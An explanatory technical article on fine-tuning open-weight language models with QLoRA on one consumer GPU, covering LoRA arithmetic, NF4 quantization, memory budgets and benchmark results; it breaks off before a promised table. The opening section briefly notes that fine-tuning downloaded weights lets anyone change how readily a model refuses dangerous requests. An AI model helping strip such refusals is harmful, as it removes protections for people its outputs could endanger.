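# Fine-tuning open-weight language models on a single consumer GPU with QLoRA

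## Open weights, fine-tuning and the memory of a graphics card

Fine-tuning means training an already trained machine-learning model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies and hobbyists use it to give a general language model a fixed output format, a house style or skill at one narrow task. QLoRA, short for quantized low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning possible on one graphics card by keeping a compressed copy of the model unchanged and training a small add-on beside it. The method needs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the license and whether or not the developer also published its data and code. Since one gaming card is enough for a model with several billion parameters, people outside the large laboratories can now change how such a model behaves, including how readily it refuses dangerous requests.

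### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for every possible next token. To write text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the function's adjustable numbers. Most of them are in matrices, which are arranged in a stack of layers, each passing its output to the next.

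Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Suppose the training text reads "So long and thanks for all" and each word is one token.

Training begins with the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token at every position: what follows "So", what follows "So long", and so on up to the last word. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For "all" that is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Had the sentence ended in "that", the loss there would have been −ln 0.08, or 2.53, and a model certain of the right word would score zero. The loss for the whole sentence is the average over its five predictions:

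L = (1/5) × Σ −ln p(next token | tokens so far)

The backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter being trained. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.

Last comes the update, which is the job of the optimizer. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each parameter. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients g and one of their squares. Leaving out some corrections, the rule is:

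m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

parameter ← parameter − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes steps roughly similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients, but m and v must stay in memory between steps. After the update, the model should give "all" a slightly higher probability in that place, and training continues with the next batch of text.

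### Before release and after it

A model goes through very many such updates before its developer releases it. Jurafsky and Martin divide this training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains the model with the same loss on requests paired with good answers. Finally, preference alignment trains it on pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. Their example is a question about how to embezzle money, where the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one gives instructions. The last two stages make up the developer's post-training, which produces most of a model's safeguards.

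According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, while post-training uses far smaller datasets on narrower subjects. Fine-tuning after release is usually smaller still, but it uses the same forward pass, backward pass and update. An outsider can download the model's parameters, called the base weights, and train them further on data they choose. Those weights may come from pretraining alone or from a model that has already been through post-training.

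Paid access to a model through a provider's service allows much less than having its weights. The customer sends text and gets text back, and can fine-tune the model only while the provider offers it and only by the provider's method. OpenAI is now withdrawing this option. On May 7, 2026, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Customers can run their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

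Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. If the license allows it, the holder can run the model offline, keep private data on the premises, inspect or change any parameter, choose any training method and pass the result on. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or correct the copies they have downloaded.

### What fills the card

The obstacle for the holder of a downloaded model is usually memory. A graphics card, or GPU, does the arithmetic of a neural network quickly because it performs thousands of operations at once, but it works on numbers in its own memory, called VRAM. Four things compete for that space during training:

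- the weights
- the gradients
- the optimizer's running averages
- the intermediate results, or activations, which are the outputs of each layer for each token

Running a model requires memory for the weights and some working space. Once a layer has passed on its output, the program can discard most of what that layer computed. During training, the program must keep these intermediate results because the backward pass uses them to compute the gradients. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so each one also needs memory for a gradient and two running averages, which training programs often store at higher precision than the weights. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes ten times as many processors as running the same model.

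Hugging Face's tutorial *Visualize and understand GPU memory in PyTorch* (2024) tracks the four uses of memory while training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 sequences of 256 tokens at a time. Memory use climbed layer by layer during the forward pass, peaked when the program computed the loss, and fell during the backward pass as the program replaced intermediate results with gradients. The tutorial estimates that each token produces about 5 million intermediate values, which explains the peak. A batch of 4,096 tokens produces about 21 billion, fourteen times the number of parameters.

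With 2 sequences instead of 16, the intermediate values number only about 2.6 billion, and memory use peaks during the optimizer's update, when gradients and temporary values together number about 3 billion. Which item overflows a card therefore depends on how much text is processed at once as well as on the size of the model, and a person who runs out of memory has to know which of the four items to shrink.

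### A small add-on and fewer bits

Red Hat (2026), the software company, estimates as a rule of thumb that gradient memory is the number of *trainable* parameters times the bytes for each, and that AdamW's running averages take twice that. Neither figure depends on the model's full size, so both shrink to almost nothing if the base weights stay fixed and only a small set of new parameters is trained.

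*LoRA*, by Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft (2021), introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They were working with GPT-3, and full fine-tuning would have produced a new copy of all 175 billion of its parameters for every task. LoRA instead freezes the model and trains thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen ones. These thin matrices, known together as an adapter, are small enough to store and share without the model.

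The frozen weights still have to be in memory, since every forward and backward pass uses them. Quantization shrinks them by storing each number in fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. People already ran quantized models, but the existing techniques didn't work for training. In May 2023, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues at the University of Washington published *QLoRA*, which described a method that did. They stored each base weight in 4 bits, which allows 16 distinct values, and expanded it to a 16-bit number whenever a calculation needed it. Only the adapter, which stayed in 16 bits, was trained. They trained one model with 33 billion parameters in under 12 hours on a single consumer card.

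Neither idea does much to reduce the memory taken up by intermediate results, which is a separate requirement, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out. This memory grows with the number and length of the sequences in a batch and with the width and depth of the model.

Two community trainers that appeared in 2023, Axolotl and Unsloth, let people use the method without writing a training program themselves. A trainer loads the model and the data and carries out the fine-tuning. According to the handbook of Modular, an AI software company, Axolotl users describe the whole job in one configuration file, while Unsloth is designed for speed and low memory use.

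### When fine-tuning is worth the trouble

Fine-tuning is not necessarily the right tool, even though it has become cheap. The main alternative is prompting, which changes the model's input text and leaves the weights alone. A prompt can hold instructions, background and worked examples, although *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the choice and order of the examples can change the results substantially. Another alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

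Andrew Ng, in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, guesses that about 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could do as well with simpler methods. For the rest, he describes several uses. Fine-tuning can raise the rate at which a customer-service bot makes the right software call from 95% to the 99% its owner needs. It can teach a model a personal style of speech that has too many quirks to list in a prompt. It can also bring a small, cheap model up to the level of a large one on a single task, and some research teams use it to improve a model's command of a particular language.

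For some narrow tasks, at least, the evidence suggests that better general models are not eroding that 25%. The software company Tessl took a different view, reporting OpenAI's closure under a heading to the effect that frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) trained a LoRA adapter at IBM for a model of 3 billion parameters, to judge whether a user's question was ambiguous and, if so, to ask a clarifying question. After 3,509 training examples, it judged 96.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 64.8% for the same model with a prompt and no fine-tuning, 79.4% for GPT-4o and 73.1% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

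The errors explain a good part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.3% of the ambiguous questions but accepted as clear only 48.1% of those that merely looked ambiguous. GPT-4o made the opposite error, missing more than half of the ambiguous ones. The small model had learned how the IBM annotators separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, which is hard to put into a rule but easy to show by example. The test questions came from the same process as the training data, which favors the fine-tuned model. Every prompted model also received the same instructions, so a prompt tuned to each might have narrowed the gap. Still, a related model trained on the same data kept its lead on questions about banking and telecommunications, which the training set did not cover.

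Sources disagree about whether to use fine-tuning or retrieval to give a model facts it never saw in training. Ng finds retrieval much simpler. Unsloth, which has an interest in the answer because it makes training software, says that fine-tuning does teach new facts and that a well-tuned model often matches or beats retrieval on specialized tasks. A model may well learn facts from fine-tuning, but retrieval may still be the better way to supply them, because an editor can quickly correct a document and a reader can check the passage behind an answer. The two methods can also be combined, as in the IBM adapter, which was built for a retrieval system where the documents supply the facts and the adapter checks whether the question is clear enough to answer.

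### The running example

The later figures all assume the same training job so that they can be compared. The model has 8 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It is dense, meaning that every token uses all of its parameters. The data are 3,000 conversations of about 500 tokens each. Training goes through them twice, for a total of about 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of what a leading model is pretrained on. The adapter covers all seven weight matrices in each layer, and its rank, the inner width of its thin matrices, is 16.

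This is ample data by current standards. Ng has seen good results with 100 examples or fewer, and Chockalingam suggests 100 to 1,000 for LoRA and QLoRA in *How to Fine-Tune an LLM on NVIDIA GPUs With Unsloth*. The IBM adapter had slightly more, at 3,509 examples.

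## How quantized low-rank adaptation works

A layer of a language model does most of its work by matrix multiplication. For each token it takes a list of numbers x, multiplies the list by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, Wx. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, the scaled product of the thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. In the running example, the rank r is 16, while d and k are in the thousands. The program doesn't have to compute BA. It multiplies x by A, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 16, and then multiplies those 16 by B to get an output of length d.

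The constant α (alpha) sets the strength of the correction. Dividing α by the rank r offsets the extra terms that a higher rank adds to the product. Researchers at Thinking Machines showed that the expected size of the first update is then the same at every rank, so a learning rate that suits one rank roughly suits another.

At the start of training, A holds small random numbers and B holds only zeros. Their product is zero, so the first forward pass gives exactly the base model's predictions. If both matrices held random numbers, training would start with noise in every layer. If both held zeros, neither would ever change, because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor. With only B at zero, B starts learning at the first step and A at the second. Changes in A have little effect while B is still small, so the adapter effectively learns slowly at first and faster later.

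### Counting what LoRA trains

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices A and B have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 as many. In general, for a d × k weight matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r(d + k) numbers, while full fine-tuning trains d × k.

Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the running example, has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each. Four belong to the attention step, which updates the numbers representing each token using information from earlier tokens. The other three belong to the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

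| Matrix | Rows × columns | Weights | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |
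| One layer | | 218 million | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 layers | | 6.98 billion | 41,943,040 |

The adapter therefore has about 42 million parameters, or 0.5% of the model's 8 billion. Nearly all the weights missing from the table are in the two matrices that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into token probabilities. These matrices hold about 1.05 billion weights and get no adapter here. At two bytes per parameter, the finished adapter is 84 MB. The reduction was even larger in the original experiments of Hu and colleagues, who adapted only two of the attention matrices in GPT-3, at rank 4, and shrank the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

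Earlier research had found that a pretrained model can still learn a task when training may move its parameters only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to each matrix is similarly simple, with a few directions accounting for most of it. That would explain why training half a percent of the parameters can be enough. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

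Thinking Machines also compares an adapter's storage capacity with the amount of information in its training data. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that a network can hold about 2 bits of information per parameter, while memorizing ordinary text takes roughly 1 bit per token. The running example has 1.5 million distinct tokens, since the second pass repeats the first, so it contains at most about 1.5 million bits. An adapter with 42 million parameters could hold about 84 million bits, more than fifty times as much.

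This comparison is crude. A network approaches the ceiling of two bits per parameter only after very long training, and a low-rank correction with enough room for the information may still be unable to express it. But the argument fits Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA learned less efficiently than full fine-tuning on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity.

### Why the arithmetic falls by a third

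LoRA also needs less computation per token, and Thinking Machines derives the saving by counting multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. Take a square matrix with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning uses it in three calculations:

- the forward pass, Wx, which takes N² multiply-adds
- the gradient for the input x, which the layers below need, and which takes another N²
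- the gradient for W itself, which takes N² more

The total is 3N². LoRA can't avoid the first two, because the frozen matrix still contributes to the output and the gradient still has to pass through it to reach the adapters further down. It does skip the third. In exchange it has to run the same three calculations on A and on B, which have N × R entries each (R being the rank), at a cost of 3NR apiece. The LoRA total is:

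2N² + 6NR

For N = 4,096 and R = 16, that comes to 33.9 million multiply-adds, about 67% of the 50.3 million for full fine-tuning. The count excludes the attention step's arithmetic, which can be considerable for long texts. In practice the gain may be a little smaller. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, each processor handled 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so each token took about a quarter less time, not the third less that the multiply-add count would suggest.

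### From 16 bits to 4

QLoRA cuts the frozen weights from 16 bits each to 4. Quantization usually divides a group of numbers by the largest absolute value among them, called the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest of a fixed set of levels between −1 and 1. To restore a number, the program multiplies its level by the scale.

If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single unusually large weight can ruin the quantization. Suppose one weight is 1.0 and all the others are below 0.05 in size. With fifteen evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, neighboring levels are 0.14 apart, so every weight except the large one rounds to zero. QLoRA limits the damage by splitting the matrix into blocks of 64 consecutive weights, each with its own scale, so the large weight affects only the 63 others in its block. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 262,144 such blocks.

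The other design choice is where to put the levels. The weights of a trained network mostly follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Dettmers and colleagues tested the weights of each hidden unit in LLaMA 7B for normality, and about 7.5% of the units failed, compared with the 5% that would fail by chance. If the levels were evenly spaced, most weights would be rounded to the few levels near zero, and the outer levels would rarely be used. QLoRA's format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), instead places the levels so that each should represent about the same number of weights.

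It does so with quantiles. A quantile of a distribution is the value below which a given share of it lies, so half of a normal distribution lies below its 0.5 quantile, which is zero. The positive levels of NF4 come from eight equal steps in probability, from 0.5 up to about 0.968. (At a probability of 1 the quantile would be infinite.) The first step ends at 0.558, where the standard normal distribution has the value 0.147, and the last ends at 0.968, where it has the value 1.848. Dividing by 1.848 makes the largest level exactly 1 and the smallest positive one 0.147/1.848, or 0.0796. The negative levels come from seven equal steps over the same range. With zero itself, that makes 16:

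−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The positive and negative levels differ because a symmetric set of 16 levels would have no exact zero, and some entries, such as padding, have to stay exactly zero. The levels are about 0.08 to 0.09 apart near the middle and almost 0.3 apart at the ends. The rare large weights are therefore rounded most coarsely, except for the largest in each block, which lands exactly on 1 or −1.

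Here is one weight going through the process. Say it is 0.025, and the largest absolute value in its block is 0.08.

1. Dividing by the scale gives 0.025/0.08 = 0.3125.
2. The nearest levels are 0.246 and 0.338, and 0.338 is closer.
3. Counting from zero, 0.338 is level 11 in the list, so the program stores the four bits 1011.
4. To restore the weight, the program looks up level 11 and multiplies by the scale: 0.338 × 0.08 = 0.0270.

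The rounding error is 0.0020, or 8% of the original weight. A weight of 0.003 in the same block would come back as zero.

### Quantizing the scales

Each block of 64 weights shares a 32-bit scale, which adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits to each 4-bit weight. Larger blocks would reduce this overhead but make rounding less precise. Dettmers and colleagues also quantized the scales, a step they call double quantization.

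The program takes 256 scales at a time. Since scales are always positive, it first subtracts their mean, which centers them on zero. It then stores each one in 8 bits and keeps one 32-bit constant for the group. A group of 256 scales covers 64 × 256 weights, so the cost per weight is now:

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits

The saving of 0.373 bits per weight comes to about 3 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. In the running example, it comes to about 325 MB across all layers, and the seven matrices in each layer take up 3.6 GB in total, compared with 14 GB at 16 bits. The 8-bit scales introduce a second, much smaller rounding error, but Dettmers and colleagues saw no loss in performance from it.

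### When memory briefly runs out

QLoRA's third memory-saving device handles sudden peaks in memory use. Training programs often use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Memory use still jumps when a batch contains a long text, and a single jump can crash a run hours into training.

Paged optimizers rely on NVIDIA's unified memory, which automatically moves data between the graphics card and the computer's main memory. When the card fills up, AdamW's running averages move to main memory, then return for the optimizer's update. Dettmers and colleagues needed paging to train a model with 33 billion parameters on a 24 GB card, which was otherwise slightly too small.

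*QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs* gives no hard measurements of paging, on the grounds that it occurs only with long texts, which are rare. It does report that paged optimizers were as fast as ordinary ones for a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB card, with 16 sequences per batch. It leaves the effect of frequent paging on speed to later work. In the running example, paging can free only about 336 MB, the space taken up by two 32-bit averages for each of 42 million adapter parameters, so a run that exceeds the card's memory by a gigabyte will still fail.

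### One layer, forward and backward

QLoRA does no arithmetic on the 4-bit codes themselves. When the forward pass reaches a layer, the program works through these steps for each matrix:

1. It restores the block scales from their 8-bit form.
2. It looks up the level for each 4-bit code and multiplies it by the block's scale. This gives a temporary copy of the matrix in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Call the copy W̃.
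3. It computes the output, y = W̃x + (α/r)B(Ax), with the adapter also in 16 bits.
4. It discards W̃, keeping only the 4-bit version.

The temporary 16-bit copy of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up 34 MB. The whole model never has to be in 16-bit form at once.

In the backward pass, the layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, written here as ȳ. The program restores W̃ from the 4-bit codes a second time and calculates three things (the small T means that rows and columns change places):

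gradient for x = W̃ᵀȳ + (α/r)Aᵀ(Bᵀȳ)

gradient for B = (α/r)ȳ(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)(Bᵀȳ)xᵀ

The program passes the gradient for x back to the earlier parts of the network and can then discard it. It keeps the gradients for A and B in memory until the optimizer has used them. It never computes a gradient for W, so for this matrix it stores 131,072 gradient values instead of 16.8 million.

The formula for A also contains x, the layer's input from the forward pass. That input must be either kept in memory or recomputed, so QLoRA by itself does little to reduce the memory used by intermediate results. For a 7-billion-parameter model processing one sequence at a time, Dettmers and colleagues report that gradient checkpointing reduces what they call the input gradients from 567 MB to 18 MB, compared with 26 MB for the adapter. Checkpointing runs the forward calculation twice, so each step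 has to restore every 4-bit weight a third time.

Because the loss is computed with the quantized weights W̃ rather than the original weights W, the adapter can learn to compensate for some of the rounding errors. It can't cancel them completely, because they are spread over the whole matrix and a rank-16 correction can act in only 16 directions. Experiments are needed to show whether it corrects the errors that matter for the model's performance.

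### The precision tests of 2023

Dettmers and colleagues first compared number formats without fine-tuning. They quantized models from four families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better, and a value of 27 corresponds to a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. Mean perplexity was 34.34 for 4-bit integers, 31.07 and 29.48 for two versions of 4-bit floating point, and 27.41 for NF4 with double quantization. The comparison has no 16-bit entry, so it doesn't show how much quantization itself raises perplexity.

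Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters for LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on each of two instruction datasets. They scored the fine-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The mean scores were 53.1% for NF4, 52.2% for 4-bit floats and 53.0% for 16-bit weights.

NF4's reported lead of 0.1 points over 16 bits is meaningless, because the eight scores behind each mean average 53.0 in both cases, to the nearest tenth. Individual pairs differ more, with NF4 1.3 points behind in one 33-billion-parameter run and 1.4 points ahead in one at 65 billion. 4-bit floats trailed 16 bits more consistently, scoring lower in six of the eight comparisons.

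These runs compare QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA. Comparisons with full fine-tuning are fewer and mostly involve smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, QLoRA scored 55.3 and full fine-tuning 54.9 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. At 11 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 60.9 and 16-bit LoRA 60.7. An earlier published result for full fine-tuning, which Dettmers and colleagues did not rerun, was 62.0. If that gap is real, it comes from LoRA and not from the 4-bit weights. QLoRA also matched full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B, but only if the adapter covered every weight matrix in the layers and not just the attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish parity with full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters, because the runs would have cost too much.

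### Does training in 4 bits cost accuracy?

The claim that QLoRA loses no quality compared with full fine-tuning assumes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning and that LoRA on 4-bit weights matches LoRA on 16-bit weights. The first assumption has held up well for jobs like the running example. In 2025, Thinking Machines tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, as long as it covered all layers and had enough capacity.

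*AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the second. It reports results for five models, each trained both ways on Commonsense-170K, a set of about 170,000 commonsense questions. All runs used rank 8 and one pass through the data. The scores are average accuracy on eight tests, in percent, with the number of runs in parentheses.

| Model | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
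| phi-1.5 (1.4 billion) | 74.8 (1) | 74.7 (6) | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.1 (1) | 71.9 (3) | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0 (3) | 83.3 (3) | −0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 87.3 (3) | 87.0 (3) | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 (1) | 88.8 (3) | −0.2 |

QLoRA scored lower than 16-bit LoRA on all five models. No single gap proves much, because scores also vary between repeated runs. On Llama-3.2-1B, where the gap is widest, QLoRA's worst run was 0.8 points below its average, and 16-bit LoRA was run only once. The two models with three runs per method are better evidence, and QLoRA scored 0.7 and 0.3 points lower on them. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher with QLoRA (84.9%) than with 16-bit LoRA (84.8%), based on one run each.

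"Less than a point, for models of 3 billion parameters and up" is therefore probably more accurate than "no loss". None of these models is exactly the size of the running example, but the closest, at 7 billion, lost less than any of the others except phi-1.5. The scores also apply only when the adapter stays separate from the base weights. Merging the two and rounding the result back to 4 bits can do far more harm. Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* that this lowered a small Llama model's arithmetic score by 13.4 points.

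Rounding might also make training harder. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the higher learning rate of its QLoRA runs to the need to learn despite quantization noise. But using LoRA may be enough to explain the higher rate, because Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

QLoRA's clearer disadvantage is that it trains more slowly than 16-bit LoRA. LoRA needs about a third less arithmetic than full fine-tuning, but QLoRA loses some of the time this saves because it has to convert 4-bit codes back into 16-bit numbers. In Islam's timings, 16-bit LoRA completed between 17% and 42% more steps per second than QLoRA, depending on the model. However, 16-bit LoRA needed much more memory, at 19.1 GiB for Qwen2.5-7B compared with 10.0 GiB for QLoRA. On a card with enough memory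 for either method, 16-bit LoRA is faster and perhaps very slightly more accurate.

AQLoRA, Islam's own method, recovers some of the lost time. It keeps a fifth of the weight matrices in 16 bits, so the program has fewer to restore. Training ran 4.8% faster on average than with QLoRA, at about the same accuracy. A faster setting puts adapters only on the upper layers so that the backward pass can stop early. It ran 11.3% faster but lost 0.1 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Islam kept the matrices with the largest rounding errors in 16 bits, expecting the choice to matter, but a random selection of the same total size did just as well in control runs.

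### Later changes to the method

LoftQ, a variant that many trainers offer, keeps the 4-bit base but changes the starting point for training. Ordinary QLoRA rounds W and begins with a correction of zero, so the first forward pass contains all the rounding error. LoftQ chooses the quantized matrix and the initial A and B together, so that the quantized matrix plus the correction from A and B is as close as possible to the original W. It can do this by rounding the matrix, fitting A and B to the remaining error, and repeating the two steps. Training then starts closer to the 16-bit model.

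DoRA, a variant of LoRA, splits each weight matrix into the lengths and directions of its vectors. It trains the lengths directly, as a short list of numbers, and uses a LoRA correction for the directions. Fine-tuning can then strengthen or weaken a feature without changing its direction. QDoRA applies the same method to 4-bit weights.

Islam's tests give little reason to prefer LoftQ or QDoRA over QLoRA for a model that already trains well. LoftQ scored 74.8% on phi-1.5 and 87.0% on Phi-3-mini, where QLoRA scored 74.7% and 87.0%. In single runs on phi-1.5, QDoRA scored 0.2 points below QLoRA with one set of training options and 0.3 points above it with another. LoftQ may help more when training goes wrong. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, with a higher rank and an unsuitable learning rate, QLoRA's accuracy fell to chance while LoftQ kept most of its accuracy.

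Newer 4-bit formats change how the base weights are stored. NF4 is only a storage format, because no graphics card can multiply its codes directly. NVIDIA designed NVFP4 for its Blackwell chips, which can multiply NVFP4 numbers without expanding them first. The GeForce RTX 50 gaming cards use these chips. Each NVFP4 code is a floating-point number with a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Every block of 16 weights has an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares one 32-bit scale.

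For the weight of 0.025 in the earlier example, with 0.08 as the largest value in its block, NVFP4 uses a scale of 0.08/6, or 0.0133, so that the largest weight becomes 6. Then 0.025 becomes 1.875, which rounds to 2 and is decoded as 0.0267, ignoring the rounding of the scale. The error is 0.0017, slightly less than with NF4, although NF4 is more accurate for some other weights. The smaller blocks improve precision because an outlier affects only the 15 other weights in its block. However, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.127 for NF4 with double quantization, which adds about 0.3 GB in the running example.

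The 2023 results for 4-bit floats therefore don't show how NVFP4 compares with NF4, even though one of the two formats tested used the same eight magnitudes as NVFP4. Hardware support for NVFP4 also doesn't automatically make QLoRA faster. The chip can multiply two NVFP4 matrices directly, but in QLoRA the layer's input x is in 16 bits. The training software must either round x to 4 bits too, which adds error, or expand the weights to 16 bits as before.

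## Choosing a card: what fits in its memory and what a run costs

Memory determines which models a card can train, because a job that needs more memory than the card has will fail with an error, whereas a slow card only makes the job take longer. You can make a fair estimate of the memory a job needs with simple arithmetic before buying or renting a card.

### Weights, gradients and running averages

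Full fine-tuning with AdamW takes at least 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight in 16 bits, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages in 32 bits. Many programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which brings the total to 16. Without that copy, rounding would erase any update that changes a weight by less than about 0.2%, because bfloat16 numbers have only two or three significant digits. Red Hat's Training Hub software keeps everything in 32 bits by default, and its formulas also give 16 bytes per parameter.

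LoRA and QLoRA need gradients and averages only for the adapter. For the running example, the sums in gigabytes are as follows, before any text goes through the model:

| | Full fine-tuning | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 16.1 | 16.1 | 5.7 |
| Adapter | none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradients | 16.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| AdamW's averages | 64.2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 32-bit master copy | 0 or 32.1 | none | none |
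| Total | 96 or 128 | 16.6 | 6.2 |

Red Hat's rule of thumb for QLoRA is half a byte per parameter, which gives 4.0 GB for 8 billion parameters. QLoRA's 5.7 GB is higher because only the layer matrices, which take 3.6 GB, are stored in 4 bits. The other 2.1 GB is for the matrices that convert tokens to and from numbers, which programs usually leave in 16 bits.

Loading the model can take more memory than training it. Red Hat warns that its software loads the unquantized model onto the card before quantizing it there, which would require 16 GB for the running example. Downloading an already quantized copy avoids this problem. Unsloth publishes such copies of many models, and NVIDIA's setup guide for its current cards uses them.

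These are decimal gigabytes. Card makers use a slightly larger unit, so a card sold as 8 GB holds about 8.6 billion bytes.

### How text raises the peak

The rest of the memory depends on how many tokens the card processes at once. Red Hat estimates the memory for intermediate results by multiplying the number of layers, the number of tokens in the batch, the number of values that represent each token, and the bytes per value. In the running example, each token takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB. This estimate counts one set of values per token at each layer, which is roughly what gradient checkpointing keeps. Some other guides multiply the figure by 10 to 30, which is probably closer to what training needs without checkpointing.

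Memory use also depends on vocabulary size, because at every position the model produces a number for each token in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 of them. Red Hat estimates the memory this takes by multiplying the number of tokens processed by vocabulary size and bytes per number, then by 8/3 to allow for temporary copies. In 16 bits, this comes to 0.68 MB per token for Llama 3.1, more than two and a half times as much as the intermediate results of all 32 layers. Calculating the loss in 32 bits doubles that figure, as does a vocabulary twice as large, such as that of Google's Gemma 3, which has about 262,000 tokens.

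The table adds both terms to the fixed part of the QLoRA sum. It leaves out the adapter's gradients because Red Hat finds that they usually don't occupy memory at the same time as the output.

| Tokens at once | Intermediate results | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one conversation) | 0.13 GB | 0.34 GB | 6.6 GB |
| 1,000 | 0.26 GB | 0.68 GB | 7.1 GB |
| 4,000 | 1.05 GB | 2.74 GB | 9.9 GB |
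| 8,000 | 2.10 GB | 5.47 GB | 13.7 GB |

In this estimate, a batch of eight 500-token conversations needs as much memory as a single 4,000-token conversation. The card must have enough memory for the largest batch in the run. If one of the 3,000 conversations were 8,000 tokens long, the average length would hardly change, but a job that otherwise needed 6.6 GB would need 13.7 GB when it reached that conversation.

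Red Hat adds up to 30% for overhead, and a card that also drives a monitor has less memory available for training. The estimate is reasonably close to measured memory use. AMD (2026) reports that 16-bit LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, with two texts of 2,048 tokens at a time, peaks at 18.3 GB with Unsloth and 24.3 GB with Hugging Face's training library. The same calculation gives 20.4 GB.

### Which models fit

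Unsloth publishes a table of minimum memory by model size. For QLoRA it lists 6 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters (8B), 26 GB for 32B and 41 GB for 70B. For 16-bit LoRA the same models need 22, 76 and 164 GB. Unsloth calls the numbers absolute minimums. Matching them to the usual card sizes gives this:

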